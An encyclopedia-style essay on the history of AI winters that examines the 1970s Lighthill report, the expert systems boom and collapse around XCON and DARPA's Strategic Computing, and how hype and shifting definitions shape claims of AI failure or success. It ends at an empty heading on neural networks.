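# AI winters and declared success: how hype and shifting definitions affect judgements of AI progress

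## What an AI winter is, and how success can be redefined

An AI winter is a period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) research and interest in it fall sharply. The field has had several booms since the 1950s, and after most of them someone has declared that AI had failed, or that it had succeeded after all. These verdicts are hard to compare because the people giving them have often used a different standard from the one researchers or funders stated at the start. This problem dates back to the first machine translation programs and also affects the 2026 claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human breadth of ability) has arrived.

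The usual chronology has two winters, one from 1974 to 1980 and one from 1987 to 1993, but both are disputed. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the winter of the 1970s never happened, despite prominent critics such as James Lighthill, whose 1973 report attacked British AI research. Haigh accepts that there was a later slump but argues that it lasted two decades. Part of his evidence is that by 2010, references to AI in a large body of English text were less than a third as frequent as at their peak, and were still declining. He also notes that no AI work won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, between 1995 and 2010.

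However, word counts and prizes track reputation more closely than they track funding, and Haigh himself adds that AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. So some of the disagreement is about what to count. The definition does not specify how far funding must fall, or whether cuts in one country or at a few large laboratories are enough.

### Where the term comes from

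In 1984, at the height of a boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at its annual meeting in Austin, Texas. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened by describing a worst case for five years later. In this scenario, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, collapses because its autonomous vehicles fail to move. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project makes no progress, and the Japanese government immediately leaves computing. Every startup fails, and large companies such as Texas Instruments lose interest. A backlash leaves no money for anything connected with AI, and everybody hurriedly renames their research projects.

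McDermott said that "some" already called this condition the AI winter, so he did not claim to have coined the phrase. It echoed "nuclear winter", the cooling of the climate that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He also said he thought the scenario was unlikely, even in a milder form. Popular accounts tend to omit these doubts and often credit a firm prediction to Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, but Minsky was not on the panel.

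Schank, also of Yale and on the panel, was more worried than McDermott. Large companies were staffing AI groups with people, many of whom had read one book on the subject. He thought those groups would disappoint and company presidents would then complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the companies but thought government funding would hold and probably grow.

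John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had built XCON, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists). He saw no reason for customers to give up on the technology if they got a useful program that fell short of their hopes. He thought they would become better informed. His objection deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the standard explanation of winters, in which hype leads to disappointment and then to cuts, assumes that disappointment leads to cuts.

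An audience member from one of the fifty largest American companies said its four-person AI group was already replacing the term "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI" altogether. The speaker called this expectation management. Schank rather approved, and would have been happier to hear that the company had some smart programmers working on hard problems. A new name can be more accurate than the old one, though it can also be an evasion.

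### The hype cycle

People who expect a winter to be followed by a spring often have a general pattern in mind, the hype cycle. The research and advisory firm Gartner draws it as a curve, with expectations on the vertical axis and time on the horizontal one, and divides it into five phases:

1. In the *innovation trigger*, a potential breakthrough and early proof-of-concept stories attract publicity. Often no usable product exists.
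2. At the *peak of inflated expectations*, publicity produces some success stories, often alongside scores of failures. Some companies act and many do not.
3. In the *trough of disillusionment*, experiments fail to deliver and interest wanes. Some producers go under, and investment continues only if the survivors improve their products enough to satisfy early adopters.
4. On the *slope of enlightenment*, more people understand how the technology can help a business. Second- and third-generation products appear, and more firms fund pilot projects.
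5. On the *plateau of productivity*, mainstream adoption takes off.

Neither axis measures what the technology can do. A technology can fall along the curve even as it improves, if buyers' expectations or complaints change faster. In its most recent hype cycle for AI, Gartner reports that concerns about generative AI have moved from model capability to the reliability of applications and return on investment.

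Technologies can also move backward along the curve. THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) reports that Gartner moved cloud AI services from the slope of enlightenment back to the trough within a year. Gartner explained that many new generative AI services had come to market and that customers had run into trouble with capacity, reliability and cost, which might be growing pains. That may well describe the market fairly, but if a technology can slide back to an earlier phase, an investor or research funder can infer rather little from its position on the curve about what will happen next.

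Researchers and journalists have checked the hype cycle against real technologies, and it has not fit them well. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for evidence of hype cycles and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. They did not conclude that hype is imaginary, but proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of technology life cycles, without necessarily keeping the hype cycle model.

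In 2016, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, his firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well." The Economist's *Free exchange* extended his work in 2024 and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through despondency to wide adoption. Many others spread without following that sequence. About six in ten of the technologies that fall into the trough of despondency do not recover.

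These fractions are rough because they depend on Gartner's choice of technologies and its judgement of where each one stood. They still undermine the idea that recovery automatically follows a slump. AI is also hard to place on such a curve because it is a collection of many techniques, and a writer who wants to show that "AI" recovered can usually find a technique that did.

### Raising the bar, lowering it, and changing the label

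Definitional drift is a change in what a term or goal means between the time someone makes a claim and the time someone judges it. It can make success harder or easier to reach.

The standard for success in AI rises when people stop counting a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern called the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck's history *Machines Who Think* calls it an odd paradox that other fields absorb the programs that work, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand a system, they regard it as just computation. Chess is the standard example. Many people considered it a mark of intelligence until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and critics then attributed the win to brute-force search.

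Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, gives a reason to doubt that the AI effect is simply unfair to the field. He compares two definitions of AI. John McCarthy defined it as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, while Minsky defined it as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Most research fits Minsky's definition better, and it has produced programs that do the tasks without being intelligent. Someone who had always held McCarthy's definition, and believed that only an intelligent machine could play great chess, could reasonably have dropped that belief after 1997 without changing their standard for intelligence. Whether a given critic did change their standard depends on what they said before that year's match.

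People lower the bar when they accept a weaker result so that they can announce success. In 2014 a professor at the University of Reading organised a Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell a machine from a person. Hernández-Orallo calls the publicity "preposterous", because the results did not differ significantly from those of earlier contests, or even from those of the chatbot ELIZA fifty years before.

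Relabelling means giving work a new name, so that its successes or failures are attributed to a different field, even if the standard for success stays the same. Neural networks are the clearest case. By the 1980s AI had come to mean symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit facts and rules, so researchers pursued neural networks under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, as Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM. In the last few years, "AI" has come to refer mainly to deep learning and generative systems, which descend from that work. Somebody who assessed AI in 2000 by looking only at work called AI would have missed the neural network research, but somebody looking back today will count it as part of AI's history, so the slump will look shallower than it did to people living through it.

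### What "winters end in declared success" can mean

People sometimes say that AI winters end in declared success. This can mean three quite different things, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

On one reading, a demonstrated result brought the money back. Deep learning fits this reading best. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and a surge of investment followed. The contest had a fixed scoring rule, so people outside the winning team could check the result. The boom of the 1980s fits less well. XCON appeared to prove that expert systems could save money, but in Haigh's account the boom also had a lot to do with government spending prompted by fear of Japan.

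Another reading is that people later said the field had been succeeding all along. In the mid-2000s Brooks called the failure of AI a "stupid myth" because AI was by then around everyone all the time. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the 1994 AAAI conference, had already described "quiet" successes, so this view was not purely hindsight. But MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011) describes a panel at which founders of the field harshly assessed the previous few decades. Minsky asked why there were no robots to send in to repair Japan's damaged nuclear reactors. He and Brooks may have agreed on the facts, since Brooks was counting programs in use while Minsky was asking about a machine that nobody could yet supply.

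Success can also be redefined by replacing the original goal with one that has already been met. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University gave a small example at the 1984 panel, according to the transcript by McDermott and colleagues. A company sets out to build an expert system, analyses what its specialists know, and finds that it now understands the matter so well that it doesn't need the system. He said AI should take some credit for that too. The company may really benefit, but it wanted a program, and the claim of success rests on the analysis that came before it. Chandrasekaran also urged his colleagues to realise that "in many ways we cannot fail", which, taken literally, means that no outcome could count against the field.

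People who change a goal do not always choose a new one they have already met. When DARPA's leaders lost faith in Strategic Computing in the late 1980s, they redirected its computer research towards high-performance numerical computing, where the new goal was a set of "grand challenges" that had not yet been met. A claim that somebody declared success by substitution therefore needs evidence both that the goal changed and that the replacement had already been met.

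### Four questions to ask of each case

Four questions help to tell these stories apart:

1. What did people say in advance?
2. What happened?
3. Who judged it?
4. Does the original wording give the same verdict?

These questions are a working tool for comparing the cases and are not based on an established method. The question about the judge is included because the people who announce a success or a failure often stand to gain or lose money or reputation. Answering the question about wording usually requires a document from before the event, since memories are prone to shift just as definitions are.

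In a rare admission of failure, Schank told the 1984 audience that ten years earlier he had promised a colleague, Eugene Charniak, results within ten years, and that he had not produced them.

McDermott's worst case, a list of conditions he set out in advance for about 1989, is a harder test. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, the expert systems industry collapsed, and many researchers renamed their work. Haigh, a historian writing some forty years later, concludes that by the end of the 1980s the disaster was unfolding just as McDermott had described.

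Judged by its original wording, much of McDermott's scenario came true, but some of it happened late and some not at all. Every startup failed in the scenario, but a few expert system companies survived. The scenario also had no money going to anything connected with AI, yet DARPA's speech recognition work progressed well, and Cyc, a large project to encode everyday knowledge, carried on into the 1990s. The Fifth Generation project ran until 1992. McDermott cannot take credit for a correct forecast, because he had told the room that he did not expect the scenario to happen.

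## The 1970s: was there a first AI winter?

The standard explanation for the disputed first winter is the Lighthill report, published in early 1973 by the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of science in British universities. British AI research did suffer afterwards, but it is much less clear that AI as a whole declined.

### The Lighthill report

The SRC had been receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an outsider's view. Lighthill held a chair in applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work in fluid dynamics. He spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, and warned readers that his report was a "highly personal view" of AI. Agar (2020) reports in *What is science for?* that Lighthill charged £491.40 for 39 full days of work.

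Accounts of the SRC's motives differ. Senior staff at Edinburgh, the most important British centre, disagreed about the aims of their research. Donald Michie wanted to work out how to design intelligent robots, while Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Richard Gregory wanted to use computers to study the mind. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, says the SRC called in Lighthill because it had heard about this disagreement. Howe led a research group there, so he saw the dispute at first hand. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, adds that the SRC thought British AI researchers were not delivering what they had promised, and worried about the cost of the American computers that Edinburgh and Sussex wanted.

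Haigh makes the strongest claim, writing in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. Agar, who worked through Lighthill's papers, claims only that the SRC gave the apparently independent report a "preliminary steer". The published text is not enough to settle the matter, because it omits Lighthill's specific comments on British research.

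The full text, which Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces along with the replies, sorts AI research into three categories:

- *Category A, advanced automation*, aimed to replace people with machines for particular purposes, such as reading printed characters, translating or assembling products.
- *Category B* stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". It covered machines and programs that mimicked human abilities, such as hand-eye coordination or problem solving, usually in a tiny setting like a chessboard or a tabletop of blocks. They did no useful work themselves, and Lighthill thought the main case for them was what they could contribute to categories A and C.
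- *Category C, computer-based research on the central nervous system*, used programs as models of the brain and of human psychology.

Lighthill found respectable progress in categories A and C, though less than researchers had hoped for. He judged category B a failure. Since he saw nothing else connecting A and C, he doubted that AI made sense as a single field.

His main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets bigger. A program that faces n alternatives at each of r steps has nʳ paths to search, so ten alternatives at each of six steps give a million paths. Programs could avoid most of this search only if programmers supplied a lot of human knowledge about the particular problem. DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer data, worked well for that reason.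 The best chess programs also depended on human knowledge but still played only at the level of an English county club player.

Lighthill added a postscript on the strongest counterexample, Terry Winograd's program for conversing in English about blocks on a table. He admired it greatly, but it needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a very narrow subject. He expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent it from being extended to a wider one.

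He also judged the field against its own promises, and wrote that discoveries in no part of it had "produced the major impact that was then promised". He conceded that it might be fairer to judge AI by what it had achieved, but thought the comparison justified because some scientists were still making wild predictions. Respected scientists had suggested in letters to him that an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale knowledge base was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He did not name these scientists. He also did not quote the promises from around 1950 and 1960 that he said the field had broken, so readers cannot check his verdict against the original wording.

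Agar's rereading helps to explain why Lighthill judged category B so harshly. Agar argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. According to an obituary that Agar cites, Lighthill once delayed a major paper on aerodynamic noise for sixteen months to rewrite it for engine designers. With that outlook, he was unlikely to favour work on robots that stacked blocks. Agar also found that Michie had drawn a similar map for the SRC years earlier, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a bridge marked with a question mark between them. He concludes that Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

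### The replies

The SRC printed four responses alongside the report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for "basic" research, whose purpose was to find out which mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour. He said most of the field's important ideas had come from this research, including the list-processing languages that researchers in A and C relied on. He thought the failure of wild forecasts had no bearing on the merit of the work. But he also wrote that there was little first-class basic work in Britain, and that much of the country's basic work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories.

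Michie complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their opinions, and had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robotics work. He compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that aerodynamics, not the building of wind tunnels, is the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight, and that AI researchers were trying to develop the equivalent theory for intelligence.

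The other two respondents were closer to Lighthill. Roger Needham, of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, basically agreed with him and called AI a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed bunch of activities. Bushell describes Longuet-Higgins as firmly on Lighthill's side. Longuet-Higgins did endorse most of the report, but in his printed comment (Chilton Computing's text) he also expressed sympathy for Sutherland's redefinition of B and proposed the name "cognitive science" for the work he valued.

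The experts therefore disagreed partly about the results and partly about what should count as a result. Judged as engineering, category B had little to show after twenty-five years, but as basic science it might simply have been young. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI laboratory, pressed this point when he joined Michie and Gregory in a debate with Lighthill at the Royal Institution. In *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, McCarthy (1990) recalled saying that scientists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it, and that Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. The BBC cut the exchange from its broadcast, so the evidence for it is McCarthy's memory.

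### What happened to the money

Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain "dried up quickly" after the report, but gives no figures. Howe describes a massive, decade-long loss of confidence in AI among British academics. Chilton Computing's overview describes the same loss in almost identical words, so the two accounts should probably count as one source.

AI research at Edinburgh seems to have suffered a serious setback but not a complete stop. In 1974 a university committee recommended keeping the research but reorganising it. The university put most of the work into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence and gave Michie a small separate unit, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. The department began teaching undergraduates in 1974/75 and over the next decade produced an influential version of the programming language Prolog. But Howe, who headed it from 1977,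 says it had only four academic staff before new government money arrived in 1983.

AI funding in the United States changed for a different reason. In the 1960s the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Defense Department, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any promise of specific results. Haigh writes that in 1973 Congress, worried about military influence over universities during the Vietnam era, prohibited ARPA from funding work not directly related to military needs. ARPA became DARPA, with the D standing for "Defense", and the civilian National Science Foundation took on more of the responsibility for basic research.

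McCarthy calls this law the Mansfield Amendment and dates it only to the early 1970s. He thought it had pushed researchers into short-range projects. At one major institution, he wrote, people still referred to the projects from before the amendment, while the later ones had "sunk without a trace". He did not think Lighthill's report had done much harm outside Britain. Howe thinks it damaged confidence in the United States too, though less than at home. McCarthy was better placed to judge the American side, and a law that bound the main American funder is a more direct explanation of what happened there than a British report. But his complaint was about the conditions attached to the money, and he does not say how much of it disappeared.

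### Haigh's case against a general winter

Haigh argues that historians have looked at the wrong people, because the big contracts went to a few laboratories while AI was spreading through many more universities and countries. He offers two sets of data, which he calls a first step.

One is the membership of SIGART, the special interest group for AI within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. Its membership grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and by between 20% and 23% a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

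Haigh also uses Google's Ngram viewer, which counts words and phrases in a large collection of printed text. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. Its use had stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period that histories usually describe as a golden age for AI.

He also cites Pamela McCorduck's description of the 1977 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, which drew nearly 1,000 registrants. McCorduck compared this figure with the ten pioneers at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, where the field got its name. Without attendance figures from the early 1970s, the comparison doesn't show whether interest rose or fell after 1973.

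McCorduck's account is more useful for another of Haigh's arguments, about who remembers the decade. Of the nine invited papers at that conference, Minsky, McCarthy and Herbert Simon's circle of former students and their students gave six. According to Communications of the ACM, people from the elite laboratories were also the most likely to write memoirs, and so to shape how the field's past is remembered. Those laboratories had the most easy money to lose. If their founders remembered the 1970s as lean years, that may well have been true of their own laboratories but not of the field as a whole.

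This explains how the story of a general winter could have spread without one taking place, but it does not show that funding held up. Anybody, including students and industrial programmers who never applied for a grant, could join SIGART for the price of a subscription. The word counts include several books attacking AI. ARPA's money was so concentrated that a deep cut at two or three laboratories could have greatly reduced funding for the whole field, even while hundreds of newcomers joined elsewhere. Annual figures for AI spending by ARPA and the SRC from about 1970 to 1980 would do much to settle this, but Haigh, Howe and Bushell do not give them.

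An AI winter requires a sharp fall in both funding and interest. Haigh's evidence indicates that interest did not fall, at least among American computer scientists and in English-language print, so there was no general winter on this definition even if funding did drop. The case is stronger for Britain, where Howe and Bushell both describe a collapse of support, although neither gives figures.

### When did it end?

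SIGART's membership never fell, so it doesn't support the usual end date of 1980. Going by the printed references, the only pause came in the mid-1960s and ended in about 1970, before Lighthill wrote his report.

British funding recovered later, in the early 1980s. In September 1982 the SRC's successor held a review meeting on what it called intelligent knowledge-based systems, and the findings became part of the Alvey Programme, a government scheme for advanced information technology that began in 1983. The month after the meeting, Needham, who had sided with Lighthill ten years earlier, co-wrote a report that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Howe's department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. He credits the change of mood to successful applications of AI, particularly expert systems.

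McCarthy says that the US Congress later left the military-relevance requirement out of its defence spending acts. He gives no year and does not describe the change as a recovery.

The phrase "AI winter" seems to have come into use only around 1984, so nobody in the 1970s could have announced the end of one under that name. The nearest thing to a public sign of confidence was the founding of the AAAI in 1979. But in explaining the new association, Lee Erman, who chaired SIGART, cited the need for independence from the ACM and did not mention a recovery in the field.

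Lighthill did claim success. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he wrote that the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish". In 1986 he gave an interview titled "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". The forecast in his report covered the twenty-five years from 1972, so he was judging it eleven years early. He had predicted that work in categories A and C would advance by moving closer to its applications, that category B would lose prestige and then funding, and that AI would break apart as a field.

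The expert systems of the 1980s, which relied on detailed knowledge of narrow subjects, fit Lighthill's prediction about applications well. The break-up he predicted had not happened by 1986, when researchers still worked in departments and societies named after artificial intelligence. He predicted the loss of funding in a report to the body that decided British grants, so he may have helped cause it in Britain.

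## The expert systems boom, its collapse and later claims of success

Expert systems helped to revive British AI funding in the early 1980s, and in the United States they set off the field's first commercial boom. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares that boom with the present one and cites estimates of investment in 1985 alone that run to about $1 billion. Almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems used the example of XCON, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) ran to check and complete orders for its VAX computers.

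### How XCON worked

A typical VAX order contained about 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, and many rules limited how they could fit together. Customers often chose incompatible parts or left out essential ones. DEC's technical editors had to catch these mistakes by hand, which delayed production, and many attempts to automate the job had failed.

John McDermott (1980), in *R1* (the program's original research name), describes a system with three stores of information:

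- A database described each of the 420 components that DEC supported, with about eight properties for each.
- The working memory held the order and whatever part of the configuration the program had completed so far.
- The production memory held the rules, each consisting of some conditions and some actions.

The program repeatedly looked for a rule whose conditions matched the working memory and carried out that rule's actions. Those actions changed the working memory, so other rules then matched. In English, one rule is roughly: if the current job is assigning devices to modules, and a disk drive with two ports has no controller, and two controllers of the right type are free, then assign the drive to both and record that each supports one device.

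Lighthill's combinatorial explosion could easily have made a program like this unworkable. On average, any of three rules could fire after a given rule, and configuring an order took about 800 steps, so there were far too many possible paths to search. XCON avoided nearly all of this search because its rules had such specific conditions that when one matched, the step it proposed was almost always safe. The program had to try alternatives for only one subtask, finding a workable order for the modules on one of the machine's data channels.

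Histories usually put the first release at 480 rules. McDermott counted 772, of which 480 were about configuration and the rest held more general knowledge that the program needed to use those 480.

In late 1979, six experts examined XCON's output for 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. After McDermott's team changed the rules responsible, the program configured all the orders correctly. This was a sensible way to debug the program but a weak test of it, because the second run used the same orders that had exposed the mistakes. DEC's decision to put XCON into its manufacturing organisation and keep extending it for years is better evidence that the program worked.

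### Savings and upkeep

According to Communications of the ACM, DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that XCON saved $25 million a year. The two figures may be compatible, since the first covers two systems, but both probably came from DEC. The company sold computers to AI researchers and was moving into AI software, so it had a reason to publicise a success.

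XCON needed constant maintenance. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, Stephen Polit says maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. The engineers who took over XCON did not know the language it was written in, and needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it alone. DEC later set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people for this work.

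XCON had about 1,000 rules when DEC's engineers took charge of it and 6,200 by 1987. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who built a similar system for AT&T, report in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993) that DEC estimated 40–50% of its product knowledge changed every year. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

XCON may still have been a good investment despite these costs. Assuming each of those 59 people cost DEC $100,000 a year, which is probably the right order of magnitude, the total would be about $6 million, well below either estimate of the savings. But DEC was an unusually favourable case. It was a large company with complicated products and had worked closely with university AI laboratories for years. Smaller customers would have needed many of the same skills but had much less to save.

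### Why databases lasted

Thomas Haigh's history in Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold, widely disputed ideas, and both led to impressive prototypes, Turing Awards and startups with close ties to universities. Relational databases became standard in large companies, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful businesses. Expert systems did not become standard, mainly because most customers struggled to develop the skills to use them. Customers also needed to hire new experts to maintain the software, which they had bought to automate expertise.

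Many vendors sold "shells", software that could apply rules but came with none. Senator argues that this was not a viable business because most of the cost lay in acquiring the knowledge, and customers wanted products that already contained the knowledge for their line of work. A new database is empty too, but a company can fill it with orders and invoices that it would have recorded anyway. Experts do not normally write down rules for their judgements as they work, so somebody has to interview them and keep the results up to date.

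Expert systems were also unreliable at the edges of their knowledge, could not learn, and handled uncertainty poorly. Some solved a problem that took up little of the user's time. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which is only a small part of a doctor's job. The most prominent specialist firms, Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp, no longer exist. Makers of workstations designed for the AI language Lisp lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines.

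### What Strategic Computing promised

DARPA set out its own plans in October 1983 in *Strategic Computing* (1983). The goal was to give the United States "a broad line of machine intelligence technology" and to demonstrate applications of it. The programme was to last ten years and cost about a billion dollars. According to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology, DARPA chose applications that would appeal to each of the military services: an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy, and robotic vehicles for the Army.

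In the most dramatic passage, which Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reproduces, DARPA wrote only that the United States "might" launch completely autonomous land, sea and air vehicles on long reconnaissance and attack missions if the technology evolved as expected. Other goals were much more precise. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* cites real-time understanding of speech with a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office, or 500 words in a noisy place.

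By 1985 DARPA had spent $100 million, and 92 projects were under way at 60 institutions. In 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the office that ran the programme. He thought DARPA should back the most promising technologies, and did not believe AI was one of them. Pamela McCorduck writes in *Machines Who Think* that he cut AI funding "deeply and brutally". At the end of that year DARPA abandoned the autonomous land vehicle.

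Hype and disappointment only partly explain why the programme lost its funding. Several of the projects did disappoint, and the programme failed to reach its goals. But Haigh also mentions the budget cuts of the Reagan years, and a different manager might have protected more of the AI work.

The vehicle project met some of its navigation objectives, and related work at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later driverless vehicles. But the Army did not get the robotic vehicles that DARPA had used to sell the programme. It was reasonable for an engineer to call the project a useful start and for a member of Congress who had voted for the money in 1983 to call it a failure.

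Speech recognition came closer to what DARPA had promised, though not only through DARPA's efforts. *Between the Booms*, another of Haigh's columns in Communications of the ACM, describes an IBM system that could reliably transcribe words from a 5,000-word vocabulary by 1984, but needed a mainframe to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, Dragon NaturallySpeaking could produce usable transcriptions of continuous speech on an ordinary personal computer. This resembles the office goal in the 1983 plan, but it arrived after the programme's ten years were up, and transcribing speech is easier than understanding it.

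DARPA's overall goal, "a broad line of machine intelligence technology", is harder to judge than the vocabulary sizes and the three applications because it has no minimum standard. A generous reader could count the speech systems and navigation software that the programme did produce as meeting it.

### How long the slump lasted

The long fall in printed references to AI was partly a fall in references to expert systems. In the late 1980s the phrase "expert systems" was as common in print as "artificial intelligence", but it then declined faster. There was a similar decline in the titles of conference papers. Senator counted the word "expert" in six of 30 titles at the first conference on deployed AI applications in 1989, and in one of 17 in 1995. These numbers are small, and the decline could reflect a change of vocabulary rather than a change of subject.

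Conference attendance is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what people called their work. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point in about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM. Research grants became harder to get, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left for other areas in large numbers, so the slump was milder in teaching than in business.

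The Turing Awards fit the same dates, but they are a poor guide to when good research took place. Edward Feigenbaum, who led the development of expert systems at Stanford, and Raj Reddy, who built speech recognition systems, received the award in 1994, when the expert systems industry had already collapsed. No further award went to AI until 2011, when Judea Pearl received it for methods of reasoning with probabilities that he had developed by 1988, years before the gap began. The gap therefore reflects how sixteen selection committees judged AI, rather than when the research was done.

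### Did DART repay DARPA's spending on AI?

People who think the expert systems era was a success often cite the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), a program for planning the movement of military forces and supplies. Strategic Computing funded its development, and the US military first used it in 1991, during the Gulf War. The usual claim is that DART saved enough money to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years.

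The claim has more than one version. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook attributes it to DARPA and connects it with the 1991 war. Other accounts say the savings had covered the cost by 1995, and cite articles published years later in IEEE Intelligent Systems (2002) and Military Review (2004). The claim therefore traces back to DARPA, which had spent the money and so is not an independent judge.

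Checking the claim would require DARPA's inflation-adjusted spending on AI since the 1960s, what the military's transport planning cost with DART, and an estimate of what the same operations would have cost without it. That estimate would account for most of the uncertainty. People usually repeat the claim without any of these figures. It could still be true, because moving an army across the world is so expensive that a modest percentage saving would be a large sum. Without the calculation, though, the claim is best treated as DARPA's own assessment.

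If the figures are right, DART would be strong evidence that AI planning techniques were useful, and perhaps that DARPA's spending was worthwhile overall. It would not show that Strategic Computing had met its goals, because logistics was not one of the three applications DARPA had chosen. However, a task force on military uses of machine intelligence had listed logistics management among the seven applications with the highest payoff, alongside the three that DARPA adopted, so DARPA did not pick the subject arbitrarily after the fact.

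### Did AI succeed under other names?

Another defence of the field was that AI had spread into ordinary software and people had stopped calling it AI. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made this argument in a CNN article in 2006. Rodney Brooks remarked in a Wired article in March 2002 that people regard a system they understand as just computation.

There is good evidence that this happened to expert systems. Haigh writes that programmers in the 1990s rebranded encoded rules for automating complex processes as "business logic", and that the same approach was central to network security. Senator adds that Oracle and other database systems acquired rule processing. He also traces NASA's rule-based system CLIPS back to XCON's family of programming languages through a commercial tool called ART.

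AT&T's configurator, PROSE, is a well-documented example from the middle of the slump. Manually produced specifications for one type of telephone equipment had generally taken seven to fourteen days to reach the factory. Wright and colleagues reported in 1993 that PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button. They were describing their own system, so some caution is appropriate, but AT&T was using it for real orders and extending it to other products. They called it "knowledge-based" and openly credited AI research for its methods.

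This argument becomes weaker when people extend it to any clever software. IBM did not regard its speech recognition work as AI, although DARPA had classified its own 1970s speech programme as AI. Counting IBM's system as a hidden AI success credits the field with work by people who were deliberately moving away from its emphasis on encoding human knowledge. A fair count needs a rule for what to include, such as a documented line of descent from a program whose developers called it AI at the time. CLIPS and PROSE would meet this rule.

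In 1983 DARPA promised autonomous vehicles and an assistant for fighter pilots, and even a generous count of AI's successes would not fulfil those promises. Business rules and order configurators are useful components of larger systems. Bostrom and Brooks were responding to the claim that AI had produced nothing of value, and they were right to reject it.

### Was the winter over by 2005?

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, declared in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that the AI winter was long over. His evidence was that industry already relied on many thousands of AI applications.

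Kurzweil's claim was premature by the definition used for the earlier slumps. In 2005 printed references to AI were still falling, conference attendance had not returned to its 1986 level, and no AI researcher had won a Turing Award for more than a decade. Kurzweil could have pointed out that attendance had been rising since about 1999, which would make 2005 part of a slow recovery. But he was mainly measuring how widely people used AI techniques, and that can rise while interest in AI as a field is low. His evidence also concerns what AI was doing in 2005, so it has little bearing on whether anybody met the goals of 1983.

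### Neural networks and the AI label

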